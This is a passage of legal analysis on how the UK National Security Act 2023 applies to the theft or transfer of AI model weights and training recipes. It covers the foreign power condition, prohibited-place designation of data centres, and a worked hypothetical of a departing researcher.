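Section 1 also requires a purpose prejudicial to the UK's "safety or interests", a phrase the Act does not define. The Home Office and Hall look for its meaning to *Chandler v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1964), a case about activists who tried to stop American warplanes taking off from the Wethersfield airbase in Essex. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held, in summary, that the phrase means the objects of state policy, which the Crown determines on the advice of ministers. The activists could not rely on their view that Britain would be safer without nuclear weapons.

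The same would apply to a researcher who gave the AI Security Institute's secret findings to a foreign government because she believed this would make AI safer for everyone. If government policy was to keep the findings from that country, she could not ask the jury to prefer her own policy. Section 1 also contains no public interest defence.

*Chandler* is less helpful for commercial AI. Governments have policies on almost everything, and Hall says "safety or interests" now covers aims such as lower inflation and new trade arrangements. If ministers want Britain to have a strong AI industry, helping a foreign competitor might count as prejudicial. Hall warns against treating competition between countries as zero-sum, and doubts that *Chandler*, a 60-year-old case about military airfields, gives enough guidance. He wants police and prosecutors to examine ministers' assessments of prejudice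 carefully. In a case about an ordinary commercial recipe, a prosecutor would avoid the problem by charging the defendant under section 2.

The defendant does not have to know that the information is protected. In Hall's view, a person who obtains information for a prejudicial purpose takes the risk that it is protected.

The test of what the defendant "ought reasonably to know" about that purpose includes the words "having regard to other matters known to them". Hall reads this to mean that the court considers what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts the defendant actually knew. Suspicion is not enough, but someone who deliberately avoids finding out the truth may count as actually knowing it.

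Suppose an engineer sells a foreign consultancy a report on ways to defeat a model's safeguards. If she knows only the client's name and the fee, a reasonable person might see nothing wrong with the sale. If she also knows that the client is interested only in attacks on British hospitals and wants her to keep the work off her company's systems, she ought to realise that the purpose is harmful to the UK.

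During the passage of the Bill, the government said the test would not catch people who acted unwittingly. Hall is not convinced, because the word "reasonably" allows a court to convict someone based on what they should have realised. He has suggested that Parliament may eventually need to remove that word or add a defence for people who did not suspect anything.

### Helping a foreign intelligence service

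A prosecutor who cannot prove that a file was a trade secret or protected information may still be able to bring other charges. According to the Home Office's *Government response to the report of the Independent Reviewer* (2025), four people had been convicted under the Act by December 2025, for assisting a foreign intelligence service, accepting a benefit from one, preparatory conduct and unauthorised access to a prohibited place.

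Section 3 covers material help with a foreign intelligence service's "UK-related activities", whether the defendant intended to help or knew, or should have known, that their conduct was likely to help. For example, an engineer might adapt an openly released model so that a foreign service can write convincing fraudulent emails to British civil servants. Even if every component is public, the engineer has helped the service with an operation against people in the UK.

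"Foreign intelligence service" covers any person whose functions include intelligence activities for a foreign power. Private contractors and some police forces can qualify. An ordinary science ministry or state-owned AI company does not qualify unless its functions include intelligence work. The prosecution does not have to identify which service the defendant helped.

UK-related activities are those that take place in the UK, or those abroad that are prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests. If a foreign intelligence service wants a training recipe for use in its own country, training a model there may not be prejudicial to the UK. But if one of the service's officers collects the recipe from an employee in London, the collection is itself an activity in the UK, and the employee has helped with it.

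Hall considers section 3 too broad. In one of his examples, an AI researcher who believes in open collaboration puts new code on a public platform, where it is likely to help a foreign intelligence service hack computers in the UK. The researcher has no contact with the service and no wish to help it. Whether this is an offence would depend on how courts interpret "likely" and "materially", and on what the researcher ought to have known.

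Courts have narrowed a similar offence in terrorism law to information that is inherently useful to terrorists, which includes a bomb manual but not a London street atlas. If they took the same approach to section 3, it would probably cover software built to break into a particular British system but not a general programming model. Hall invited the government to clarify the section's scope, but the Home Office stressed the importance of prosecutorial discretion and promised to keep the matter under review.

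Section 3 has defences, including one for people acting under a legal obligation in UK law and another for activities the UK has agreed to. An employee whose home country requires its citizens to help its intelligence agencies cannot use the first, because that obligation comes from foreign law.

### Taking benefits

A person commits an offence under section 17 by accepting a material benefit that they know, or ought reasonably to know, comes from a foreign intelligence service. The maximum sentence is 14 years for accepting the benefit and 10 years for only agreeing to accept it.

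In one Home Office example, a foreign service pays an estate agent's school fees in return for clients' details. Investigators can prove the payments but cannot recover evidence of what the agent passed on. The same could easily happen in an AI case if a researcher explained a training method over dinner. There might be no copied file, but bank records would still show the service's payments for the dinner, the flight and a "consultancy". Free computing time could also be a benefit, because it is worth money. So could a donation to the researcher's laboratory, because the offence includes accepting a benefit for someone else.

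Reasonable payment for goods or services is excluded, unless providing them is itself an offence. A normal fee for a public lecture on machine learning would probably be excluded, but the same fee for teaching intelligence officers how to attack British networks would not be, because the lesson could be an offence under section 3.

### Preparing to take weights

Section 18 allows the police to act before the weights are stolen. It makes it an offence to prepare for certain other offences, including those in sections 1, 2 and 4, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Preparing to steal a trade secret has a higher maximum than stealing one, an oddity that Hall expects judges to take into account when sentencing.

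An engineer might find out which servers hold a model's checkpoints, request access that her job does not require and rent storage under a false name. Each step could be innocent, but if she takes these steps because she intends to copy the weights for a foreign state, she may have committed the offence without copying any files.

Under section 18, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended an act that would amount to one of the listed offences. For a planned theft of trade secrets, the act must involve material that would qualify as a trade secret and have a link to a foreign state. An engineer who makes the same preparations to start her own company falls outside the section. But the intention need not be very specific. In a Home Office example, someone plants an infected memory stick at a sensitive government site and is arrested before anyone knows whether the result would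 have been sabotage or the theft of protected information. It is enough that the person intended one or the other.

### Data centres as prohibited places

Sections 4 and 5 protect sites called prohibited places. Neither requires a foreign link or a secret. Section 5 makes it an offence to access, enter or inspect a prohibited place without authority if the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that they lack it. The maximum prison sentence is six months. Section 4 covers a wider range of conduct, including merely being near the site, but requires a purpose prejudicial to the UK. The maximum is 14 years.

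Some private buildings are already prohibited places because of the work done in them. Section 7 covers any UK building used to develop the armed forces' weapons or "other equipment or capabilities", or for research relating to them. A "building" can be part of a building, so a rented hall in a commercial data centre would probably qualify while a company was using it to train a targeting model for the Royal Navy. It may not be obvious from outside that such a place is prohibited, as Hall observes of arms factories.

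Under section 8, the Secretary of State can designate other sites by regulations if they reasonably consider it necessary to protect the UK's safety or interests. The matters to take into account include the nature of any information "held, stored or processed" there. Those words fit a data centre that holds the secret weights of an advanced model. The regulations could name one site or describe a class of sites, such as buildings that store models with specified dangerous abilities. The Home Office says using a description can keep the most sensitive sites off a public list.

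The nearest precedent comes from the nuclear industry. *The National Security (Prohibited Places) (Civil Nuclear) Regulations 2023* cover the Nucleus building at Wick Airport in Scotland, as well as land and buildings that hold certain equipment or software. *The National Security Act 2023 (Prohibited Place) Regulations 2024* added another site, and Hall names the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre in West London as a designated place. He mentions no AI data centre, and no later designation appears to name one.

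The government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but this does not make them prohibited places. The law firm Burness Paull's *UK data centres classed as critical national infrastructure* describes the classification as putting them on an equal footing with water and energy services.

Designation would help most when the prosecution could not prove that an intruder had a foreign sponsor. Someone who broke into a designated data centre to steal weights would commit at least the section 5 offence, whatever the weights were worth. It is less clear how the law would treat a thief who copied them over the internet. Both sections apply to access "by electronic or remote means", and the Home Office gives the example of hacking into a site's security cameras to inspect it.

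A prosecutor could say that logging into a server inside the building is electronic access to the building. The defence would reply that the hacker reached a computer, not a place, and learned nothing about the site. On the prosecutor's reading, every customer of a cloud service hosted there would also be accessing a prohibited place, although ordinary customers would have permission and no harmful purpose. The hacked cameras are different because they let the intruder see the site. Parliament plainly meant to cover some hacking, but the wording doesn't settle whether that includes copying a file.

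## When a departing researcher's copying or keeping is unauthorised

A prosecutor who has shown that a file is a trade secret must also show that the defendant had no right to do what they did with it. Under section 2(3), as enacted, conduct is unauthorised if the person "is not entitled to determine whether they may engage ..." and has no consent from anyone who is entitled to decide. According to Hall's annual review, *The National Security Act in 2024* (2025), the wording is complicated because it must allow for lone inventors, who need nobody's permission to share their own secrets. A laboratory's employee is rarely in that position, because the laboratory normally owns the weights and the research. She therefore needs its consent, which may cover only some acts and can end.

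### What the researcher has to know

The prosecution must also prove that she knew her conduct was unauthorised, or ought reasonably to have known it from the other things she knew. Section 1 applies the same test to a prejudicial purpose. Hansard's *National Security Bill Debate* (2023) records that the government amended both sections to refer to other things the defendant knew while the Bill was in the House of Lords.

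Two engineers who make the same copy could therefore get different verdicts. Suppose one was trained last month on the ban on personal devices. The other has just arrived from a laboratory where everyone used their own laptop, and her new team leader has told her to do the same. If the team leader had no power to allow this, her copying is also unauthorised, but she has little reason to realise it. An engineer who never read her contract is in a weaker position than the new arrival, because she knows she signed one and could expect it to restrict what she takes home.

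The test concerns permission only. Under section 2's wording, the defendant doesn't have to know that the material is a trade secret, so an engineer who thinks a recipe is worthless can still commit the offence if she knows she isn't allowed to take it. An honest belief that the recipe was already public would help her defence more than a belief that it was worthless, since people don't usually need permission to keep public information.

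### One researcher, from first access to last day

Ruth is a hypothetical researcher who works on training data at a London laboratory. Her contract bans copying company files to personal accounts and requires her to return or delete everything when she leaves. The training recipe she works on is a trade secret. The analysis below applies section 2 to her case. No court has decided a case like it.

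When Ruth opens the recipe, edits it and saves new versions in her ordinary work, she obtains, copies and records a trade secret with the laboratory's consent. That consent probably does not extend to another team's checkpoints, even if her login gives her access to them. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 defines unauthorised access in very similar words. In a 1999 case under that Act about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to view some customers' accounts did not cover other accounts of the same kind.

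It is harder to say whether the researcher's purpose can make permitted copying unauthorised. If she saved the recipe to her work laptop, as her job allows, but meant to give it to a foreign ministry, she could argue that the laboratory had consented to the copying. The prosecution would reply that the laboratory had consented only to copying for work. The prosecution might avoid this argument by charging her for what she did with the file afterwards.

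In March 2026 Ruth uploads the recipe to her personal cloud account to read on the train. This is copying, and she knows her contract forbids it. It is still not an offence under section 2, because she is not acting for a foreign state or trying to benefit one. The laboratory could dismiss or sue her.

A departing researcher can copy or record a trade secret without transferring a file. The High Court case *Braunford LLP & Anor v Pierre Allain* (2025) concerns Allain, a data scientist at the London trading firm G-Research who accepted a job with a competitor, Citadel Securities. Over three days around his resignation, he took 1,087 photographs of his laptop screen with an iPad that Citadel had given him as a welcome gift. He had also been keeping text files of notes for months. Under section 2, photographing a screen would be copying and typing up notes would be recording. Allain admits taking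 the photographs and making the notes but denies liability, and City AM's *The compromising iPad photos that dragged a London quant trader to court* reports that nobody suggests he committed a crime.

When Ruth resigns in May, the laboratory's consent to her using the files does not end, because she is still an employee and needs them to hand over her work. The laboratory can end its consent before she leaves by telling her to stop work or by putting her on garden leave, which means paying her to stay away until her notice runs out. Allain's employer did this for twelve months. If her login still works after that, it is an oversight, and an email telling her to stop would make it hard for her to claim she thought she still had consent.

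From Ruth's last day in July, the question is whether she "retains" the recipe without authorisation. One Home Office example of unauthorised conduct is keeping information after leaving an organisation, in breach of one's employment terms. Even if the laboratory had let Ruth keep the recipe on her own laptop for work, that permission would have ended with the job. The wording of section 2(3) supports this, because the test is whether she has consent, so consent she once had is not enough.

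The Home Office's example depends on the terms of employment. If Ruth's contract did not mention returning files, the prosecution would have to rely on the general duty of confidence that former employees owe. The prosecution would then find it harder to prove that she ought to have known she could not keep an old copy, especially if the laboratory never asked for it back.

### Keeping a file for a new reason

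In October a research institute run by a foreign science ministry offers Ruth a job. She remembers the file and decides to keep it so she can take it with her. She had no such plan when she copied the file in March, so the copying was not an offence, but keeping it now probably is.

Under section 31(5), the foreign link exists if a person intends "the conduct in question" to benefit a foreign power, and that conduct is now keeping the file. On this reading, Ruth commits the offence in October, before she has sent anything to anyone. She must be keeping the file for the state's benefit, so it would not be enough that she had come to admire the country while the file lay forgotten in her account.

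"Conduct" in the Act includes omissions, so Ruth's failure to delete a file that she has a duty to delete can count, even if all she did in October was change her mind. A person also retains a trade secret by keeping it under their control, which would include keeping it in a cloud account. Her more practical defence is that a change of mind leaves no evidence. The prosecution would need evidence such as a message to the institute promising the file, or proof that she moved it to a new drive the week she accepted the job.

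Another Home Office example supports the same conclusion. A disgruntled former employee of a UK nuclear technology company travels abroad, intending to benefit a foreign power by disclosing secrets he has retained. The Home Office concludes that he has committed an offence, without saying that he has disclosed them. If he has not, the only act he has completed is retaining them.

The same reasoning applies to copies made before section 2 came into force on 20 December 2023. If Ruth had copied the recipe that November, the copying could not be an offence under section 2. But if she still had the file in October 2026 and was keeping it for a foreign state, she would be retaining it while the section was in force. A court would be punishing her for keeping the file after the law changed, when she could have deleted it. Parliament excluded involvement in earlier activity from the Act's power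 of arrest, but it did not exempt material acquired earlier from section 2. This is a reading of the text that no court has confirmed.

An old file also becomes a weaker basis for a charge, because the recipe must still be a trade secret while Ruth is keeping it for the foreign state. By 2026, other people may have published much of a 2023 recipe in their papers.

### Passing the file to a new employer

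Ruth starts at the institute in January and discloses the recipe by emailing it to her new manager, who obtains it. If she had instead shared the password to her cloud account, she would have provided access to the recipe. The institute's approval is irrelevant because the secret belongs to the London laboratory.

If Ruth had joined a private competitor with no connection to a foreign state, section 2 would not apply. The laboratory could sue, and prosecutors could consider other offences. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, mentions fraud by abuse of position and offences under the Computer Misuse Act. City AM reports that another former G-Research employee, Ke Xu, went to prison for four years after the firm suspected him of taking its intellectual property to China.

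A researcher who has left without a file might ask a former colleague to send it. In *EMJ Plastics Limited v Mekina Industries Limited & Ors* (High Court, 2026), the employer alleged, among other things, that a former employee had copied documents and that a serving employee had passed on information through WhatsApp. Solicitor News' *High Court rules former employees misused company information* reports that the employer won. If Ruth asked a friend at the laboratory for the latest data mixture and the friend sent it, the friend would disclose it and Ruth would obtain it. Having access to the data mixture does not entitle the friend to consent on the laboratory's behalf.

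The people who receive the material may not know where it came from. Managing IP's *Supreme Court backs former employee in trade secrets case* reports that, in a civil case about mosquito nets, the court cleared Trine Sig, a former employee who had not learned the relevant secrets and did not know that a colleague was using them. Under section 2, which may be stricter, a manager who knows that Ruth came straight from a competitor and produced a finished recipe in her first week might be guilty, because the manager ought to have realised that Ruth had no permission to share it.

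Under section 35, if a company commits the offence through an officer's neglect, the officer is also guilty. A director who ignored warnings about what new recruits were bringing with them could be liable without having seen the files.

### What the researcher remembers

Suppose instead that Ruth deletes the recipe in July, as her contract requires. She still remembers a good deal of it.

The government clearly thinks the Act can apply to knowledge in someone's head. In *Former Armed Forces personnel training foreign militaries could be prosecuted under National Security Act*, the Ministry of Defence warned that former pilots who train foreign forces could commit the section 1 offence, because "information" includes tactics, techniques and procedures. That definition also applies to section 2. "Conduct" includes statements, so describing a secret training recipe in conversation can be disclosure.

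Simply remembering the recipe is much less likely to count as retaining it. "Possession" and "control" suggest something that a person could give back or destroy. If memory were enough, a researcher who had decided to help a foreign state would commit the offence continuously and could stop only by changing her mind. A court would probably look for a further act, such as telling someone the recipe or writing it down.

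#### The civil rule on skill and secrets

Civil courts have long had to separate an employer's secrets from the skill that an employee takes to the next job. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's 1986 decision in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*. Mr Fowler was the sales manager of a company that sold chickens from vans. He left to set up a rival business, knowing the company's customers, delivery routes and prices. His contract did not restrict what he could do after he left, and the court held that he was free to use this knowledge.

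The case distinguishes three kinds of information, which the Competition Law Association's *Summary Note Strategy Tactics Trade Secret Litigation* (2025) describes as trivial information, merely confidential information and true trade secrets. An employee must protect merely confidential information while employed, but may use what they remember of it afterwards unless a valid contractual restriction prevents this. They must keep true trade secrets confidential even after leaving. To tell the two apart, a court considers the nature of the job and the information, whether the employer stressed its secrecy, and whether, as Chambers and Partners puts it, the information "can be isolated" from what the employee is free to use. Deliberately memorising a customer list is a breach of duty, much like copying it.

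Later cases have kept to this approach, even though the 2018 Regulations introduced a statutory definition of a trade secret. The Competition Law Association notes that employment cases rarely include a separate claim under the Regulations, and that in *Playtech v Games Global* the outcome of that claim essentially depended on the claim for breach of confidence. In the *EMJ* case, the employer did not press its claim based on the EU directive behind the Regulations. A criminal court will therefore find plenty of guidance on what departing employees may use, but less on the Regulations' definition, which is the civil definition closest to the one in section 2.

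#### Whether a criminal court would follow it

Fowler's knowledge of prices and routes might well be a trade secret under section 2. Competitors did not generally have it, it was commercially valuable, and a sensible company would try to protect it. The Act's definition may therefore include some information that *Faccenda* leaves former employees free to use. If so, the civil rule can affect the offence only through the meaning of "unauthorised".

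If civil law allows a departing researcher to use what she remembers, she is arguably "entitled to determine" whether she does so. Hall reasons in this way about reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a product that is on sale. Civil law generally permits it, so he concludes that someone who discovers a secret this way and then discloses it does nothing unauthorised. The EU directive also protects employees' use of experience and skills they gained honestly at work.

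For general skill, a criminal court would probably draw the line where civil courts do. A prosecutor could object that section 2 contains no exception for skill, and that *Faccenda* protects a person's ability to earn a living, not to help a foreign government. But the foreign link is a separate element of the offence, and it is hard to see how it could remove an entitlement Ruth otherwise had.

Confidential information that falls short of a *Faccenda* trade secret is a harder case, because much may depend on the contract. If a reasonable clause protects named projects after Ruth leaves, disclosing them could be unauthorised. A clause covering everything she learned at work should not have that effect, since English courts will not enforce a contract that stops people using their own skill. When the Home Office refers to breaching terms of employment, it presumably means terms that bind the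 employee.

Ruth's ability to notice early that a training run is about to fail is skill, even if she acquired it at the laboratory's expense. So is her judgement about whether a dataset is clean. But the exact proportions of each data source and the order of the training stages probably remain the laboratory's secret, even if she keeps them only in her memory, because they are easy to separate from her skill. She could recite them in two minutes, and a stranger could use them without her experience.

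Failed experiments are the hardest case. Ruth knows that a promising method collapses in large models. If she avoids it in her new job without saying why, she discloses nothing, and section 2 does not cover use alone. If a colleague proposes the method and she replies that it fails above a certain size, she has disclosed a result. A jury might struggle to distinguish her reply from the advice any experienced engineer would give.

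The evidence in Allain's case shows how difficult it can be to tell a stolen method from an employee's own ability. He wrote in his notes that he could "replicate" a trading strategy called Humber for a competitor, and the two sides dispute what he meant. According to Maitland Chambers' *Expert evidence ordered in corporate espionage case*, the judge wanted a single, jointly instructed expert to address whether a third party could have built a valuable strategy from what Allain took. A criminal court could similarly ask whether another engineer could rebuild the recipe from a researcher's disclosures. If so, the disclosures contained more than general skill.

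### When the owner agrees to the transfer

Section 2 does not apply if the laboratory itself decides to give its weights to a foreign state. A board that approves the transfer is entitled to make that decision, and the engineer who sends the file has its consent. This is true even if the decision is unwise, or if a foreign government owns most of the shares and chose the directors. This reading follows from section 2(3), though no court has ruled on it. The protected information offence could still apply, because it does not depend on lack of authority.

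Consent must come from someone with the power to give it. A chief executive who secretly sold the weights for a bribe would probably lack that power, because companies do not authorise executives to sell company secrets for personal profit. If two laboratories trained a model together and agreed that neither would share it alone, one laboratory's consent would not be enough.

Ministers have other powers to stop a transfer that the owner wants. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can review a deal that may put national security at risk, and can block it, impose conditions or undo it. Artificial intelligence is one of the sectors in which a buyer must get approval before taking a large enough stake in a company. The Act also covers acquiring assets such as trade secrets, source code and algorithms, so it could cover a licence to use a model's weights. In July 2022 ministers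 used the Act to stop the University of Manchester licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. However, the parties have no general duty to report a transfer of assets, so ministers may not learn of one until after the files have been transferred.

Export controls apply regardless of who owns the material or whether the owner consents. A person needs a licence to send controlled software or technology abroad, including by email. The control lists cover particular military technologies and dual-use ones, which have both civilian and military uses. The weights of a model built for a weapons system are likely to need a licence, while those of a general-purpose language model may not be listed. Even unlisted weights need a licence if the exporter knows that the recipient intends to use them in developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The government can also require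 a licence by telling an exporter that an unlisted item may be for military use in certain countries, including China.

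## The link to a foreign state

A researcher who knowingly takes a trade secret without permission commits the trade secrets offence in section 2 only if her conduct is linked to a foreign state. Section 31 defines that link, which the Act calls the foreign power condition. Hall (2025) observes in his annual review, *State Threats Legislation in 2024*, that because section 2 does not require harm to the UK, only this condition prevents an unscrupulous business rival from being prosecuted under national security law.

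A prosecutor can prove the foreign power condition in two ways. One is to show that the researcher acted for a foreign power and knew, or had good reason to know, that she was doing so. The other is to show that she intended to benefit a foreign power, which need not have known about her. Hall calls the first "tasked" and the second "untasked".

### Who counts as a foreign power

The definition of "foreign power" in section 32 covers heads of state acting in a public capacity, governments and their agencies, authorities that run part of a country, and governing parties. It also covers the governments of a federal state's constituent territories, such as California and Bavaria. The UK Parliament left the definition unchanged when it amended the Act in 2026.

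It is less clear which local authorities count. Hall thinks the Act's wording on authorities that run an area will cover the regional bodies of the Chinese state, which may act without orders from Beijing, but he finds it implausible that Parliament meant to include every foreign government body. The wording probably covers a provincial government that recruits engineers for its own AI programme, but not a district council that collects rubbish.

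State-owned companies are not on the list. When peers proposed adding companies to the definition in January 2023, the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe replied, according to Hansard, that this was unnecessary because the condition already covered indirect links through companies. Hall describes the omission as deliberate. The omission matters for AI because a researcher is more likely to leave for a company than for a ministry.

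### Acting for a foreign power

Section 31(2) gives a non-exhaustive list of four situations in which the law treats conduct as done for a foreign power. The foreign power may have instigated the conduct, or directed or controlled it. It may have provided money or other help "for that purpose". In the fourth situation, the person acted in collaboration with the foreign power or with its agreement. This covers an engineer who thinks of the theft herself and proposes it to a foreign official, if the official accepts.

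An agreement needs no formalities. Hall does not think a government agrees to something merely by tolerating it, although tolerance may be evidence of an agreement. On his reading, a government that only knew what its companies were copying would not have agreed to it.

The foreign power does not have to ask for a particular file. Section 31 also covers an act that is part of a wider course of conduct. The Home Office explains that this is meant for people who have a general task and choose the details themselves. If a ministry pays an engineer a monthly fee for anything useful from her laboratory, and she decides to send the training recipe, she is acting for the ministry.

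The link can also run through intermediaries. If a consultancy in London hires the engineer on the instructions of a company in a third country working for the ministry, her conduct has an indirect relationship with a foreign power. The prosecution must still prove that she knew about that relationship or ought reasonably to have known. The amendment papers for the UK Parliament's *National Security Bill* show that Lord Marks and Lord Purvis tried to limit this part of the condition to actual knowledge. The words "ought reasonably to know" stayed in the Act.

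If the consultancy pays three times the normal rate, asks only about unreleased methods and insists on meeting abroad, a reasonable person would conclude that something improper was going on, but a private competitor might behave the same way. The prosecution needs facts that point to a state, such as a reference to "the ministry" in an email, or a client who wants to know which of the laboratory's models the British armed forces use.

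Foreign funding caused some concern in Parliament, because well-known charities receive money from foreign governments. The government answered that meeting the condition is not wrong in itself and that an offence requires more. Hall accepts this but notes that some offences require very little more. The government's answer is more convincing for section 2, which also requires the person to have dealt with somebody else's secret without permission.

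### Intending to benefit a foreign power

Under section 31(5), a person's conduct has the required link if they intend it to benefit a foreign power. Nobody needs to have asked for the material, and under section 31(6) the prosecution need not identify a particular foreign power. The Home Office gives the example of someone who hopes to be paid by any willing foreign power.

Hall sees several reasons for this route. It covers disillusioned officials who plan to sell secrets to the highest bidder, and "patriots" who help a government on their own initiative. It also helps when investigators cannot prove which state was behind an operation, or when agents of one country pretended to represent another. An engineer who believes she is helping France intends to benefit a foreign power, even if her contact works for Russia.

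This route has a stricter mental element than the first. The prosecution must prove what the engineer actually intended, because the words "ought reasonably to know" do not apply. If she offers weights on a criminal forum to anyone who will pay, she can argue that she did not have a state in mind and would have sold just as willingly to a private buyer. A message offering the same weights to three embassies would defeat that argument, even if none of them replied.

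The benefit can be small. Hall points out that the Act does not qualify the word, and that the foreign power need not want the secret for its own activities but might plan to pass it to local businesses. Still, the benefit must go to a foreign power, which section 32 defines as a government or similar body, and not to a country in general. An engineer who wants her home country's companies to succeed does not necessarily intend to benefit its government. A prosecutor would answer that governments want their companies to succeed. That is often true, but the prosecution would have to prove that the engineer had the government in mind. No court has decided the point.

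#### Whether awareness of the benefit is enough

According to the Home Office's notes, people can intend to benefit a foreign power even if they act for money or out of a grievance against the UK. An engineer who sells model weights to a foreign government may care only about the money, but to get paid she has to give that government what it wants.

The Home Office says in the notes that the test will also be met if a person "is aware that their conduct will benefit the foreign power" and chooses to act anyway. This would apply even if the person does not want the benefit and does not need it to achieve their aim.

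The criminal law already has a rule about unwanted consequences. In *Regina v Woollin* (1998), a man had thrown his child to the floor but denied that he had meant to kill. The House of Lords held that people can intend a result they do not desire, but only if the result is virtually certain, barring some unforeseen event, and they realise this. On the usual reading, a jury may then find that the defendant intended the result, but does not have to.

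Suppose an engineer gives a recipe to a private company that she knows must send all its technical documents to a ministry. The ministry is virtually certain to benefit and she realises it, so a jury could find under *Woollin* that she intended that benefit. The Home Office's approach leads to much the same result, except that under the notes proof of awareness establishes intention, whereas under *Woollin* the jury may still decline to find it.

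The difference grows as the benefit becomes less certain. If the company only sometimes shares its work with the ministry, the benefit is likely but not virtually certain, and *Woollin* does not help the prosecution. The notes refer to awareness that the conduct "will" benefit the foreign power, which suggests near certainty, but they do not state how certain the benefit must be, so a prosecutor might try to use them where the engineer knew only that a government would probably gain.

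The wording of section 31 counts against this. It covers a person who acts on behalf of a foreign power if they know or ought reasonably to know it, but for a person who acts alone, Parliament chose the word "intends". If awareness were always enough, Parliament could have written "knows" in both places. The notes therefore seem to go further than the statute, and a court would probably apply *Woollin* instead. The defence could argue for an even narrower reading, in which intending conduct "to benefit" someone means having that benefit as one's aim. This would exclude all side effects.

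#### Hall's concern about a condition without contact

In his review, Hall lists the condition among the parts of the law that need particular vigilance, because it "does not require any contact with a Foreign Power". Many lawful activities benefit other countries, such as campaigning for weapons for Ukraine or for the return of the Elgin Marbles to Greece, promoting foreign trade, or supporting the country one emigrated from. Hall emphasises that none of this is a crime, since the condition is only one element of an offence, but he thinks the government may have to do more to reassure people. He also mentions the American "China Initiative", where action against foreign espionage led to perceptions of racial profiling.

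That risk is real in AI, where laboratories recruit from all over the world. Two engineers might take the same file to start the same kind of business. If one of them has written affectionate messages about her home country's technology policy, the prosecution has evidence against her that it lacks against the other.

Hall considered confining the untasked route to the most serious offences but concluded that this would not be feasible, partly because it would let off someone who offered to run foreign interference campaigns for whichever state paid most. He thinks the case for the route is stronger for some offences than for others.

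The security minister, Dan Jarvis, did not address this concern in his reply to the review, the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025). He welcomed Hall's three formal recommendations, none of which dealt with the condition. The government has since presented the lack of contact as an advantage. In a Lords debate in June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, a minister assured peers that the new legislation would cover "self-directed" acts, which foreign actors inspire but do not direct.

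### Seven destinations for the same recipe

Ruth, the hypothetical researcher, has left her London laboratory with a copy of its training recipe and knows she has no permission to keep or share it. Whether she commits the trade secrets offence now depends on where she takes it. No court has ruled on comparable facts, so the results below come from applying sections 31 and 32.

#### A state laboratory

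The foreign power condition is easiest to prove when a foreign science ministry runs the laboratory, because the laboratory is then either part of the government or one of its agencies. Section 31(7) confirms that a foreign power's own employees can meet the condition. When Ruth emails the recipe to her manager for use in the laboratory's work, she acts on the laboratory's behalf and plainly intends to benefit it.

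Her best defence is that, in the months before she sent the email, she kept the file as a record of her own work, and that the laboratory hired her for her skill. This might defeat a charge of retaining the recipe for a foreign power, but not a charge of disclosing it. The outcome would probably depend on her messages with the recruiter, especially if someone had asked what she could bring. If a private contractor manages the laboratory, the prosecution would also need the laboratory's founding documents and contracts to show that it is a government agency.

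#### A state-owned company

Suppose instead that Ruth joins a company that a foreign government owns outright. The company is not itself a foreign power, so the prosecution would try to show that the state was acting through it. The prosecution would have a good case if a ministry had told the company to build a national language model, received regular reports on it and approved the hiring of foreign specialists. The Home Office says that a foreign power's significant control over a company "may be relevant", which suggests that control alone does not prove the link.

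The prosecutor could also argue that Ruth intended to benefit the government as the company's owner, since any increase in the company's value makes the state richer. The defence has a strong answer, because Parliament left state-owned companies out of section 32, and the omission would have very little effect if every benefit to such a company counted as a benefit to the state.

So ownership alone should not be enough. Hall thinks that whether a company is acting as a puppet will be a question of fact. If Ruth had read a message in the team's chat that the ministry needed the new method by March, that would be much better evidence than the shareholder register.

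#### A private company with state investment

A government fund that owns 15% of a private company has less control over it, but the fund's money may provide another link to the state. Conduct counts as done for a foreign power if that power gave financial assistance "for that purpose". Suppose the fund paid for a project to reproduce the abilities of a leading British model, and Ruth disclosed the recipe to the project team. The prosecution could argue that her disclosure was part of a course of conduct that the state had financed.

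Ruth's lawyers would reply that the fund had paid for honest research, and that the words "that purpose" must refer to the taking or sharing of the secret. This is probably the better reading, because otherwise one dishonest employee could turn any project with a foreign government grant into an operation on behalf of a foreign state, without anyone in the government knowing. But the wording allows the prosecution's reading, because it refers to a course of conduct as well as to individual acts.

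The investment agreement would be the main evidence. If it entitled the government to the project's technical results, and Ruth had read it, she would have known that the government would almost certainly receive the recipe. A passive stake that the fund had bought on the stock market would prove very little.

#### A start-up that applies to a state talent scheme

Ruth might start her own company and apply to a foreign government's scheme for attracting skilled scientists, as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding did in an American case. Her application could be the most important document at the trial. If she wrote that her training method would help the government build a national AI industry, the prosecution would have her own statement of whom she meant to benefit. It would not matter whether any official had read the application or whether the government had rejected it.

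The defence would say that founders write whatever they think will get them a grant, and that Ruth wanted to benefit from the government rather than to benefit it. The prosecution must also connect her intention to "the conduct in question", which is copying, keeping or disclosing the recipe. A general promise to create jobs with her experience does not show why she kept a particular file, but a technical appendix based on the stolen recipe would come close to showing it.

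If Ruth copied the file before she heard of the scheme, the application can only help to show why she kept it. Drafts of the application and private messages to a co-founder could show whether she meant what she wrote. If the scheme then pays her to develop the recipe, the prosecution can also argue that she is acting with a foreign power's financial assistance.

#### A state university

Public funding does not make a university part of the government. Ruth could point out that British universities also depend on public money but choose their own research, and that her new department intends to publish its results. Publication would help the foreign government no more than anyone else, so the plan to publish is weak evidence that she meant to benefit that government in particular.

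Some universities have much less independence. A university may be an agency of the government if a ministry appoints its leaders and decides what it researches. In a one-party state, a committee of the governing party may run the university, and the party is itself a foreign power. Hall mentions that the question of who really controls a foreign university could affect perceptions of working for it.

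The prosecution would probably do better to focus on Ruth's project than on the whole university. A contract under which her group trains a model for the defence ministry links her work directly to a foreign power, even if the university is otherwise independent. The contract would also show whether the group had to deliver its methods to the ministry or was free to publish them. Ordinary academic collaboration, in which nobody takes a secret, does not meet the other elements of section 2.

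#### An allied government

Section 32 makes no exception for allies, and Hall confirms that the law applies to friends and enemies alike. The amendment papers for the UK Parliament's *National Security Bill* show that Lord Marks and Lord Wallace proposed excluding NATO members while the Bill was in the Lords. This was a probing amendment, which peers use to make the government explain its position.

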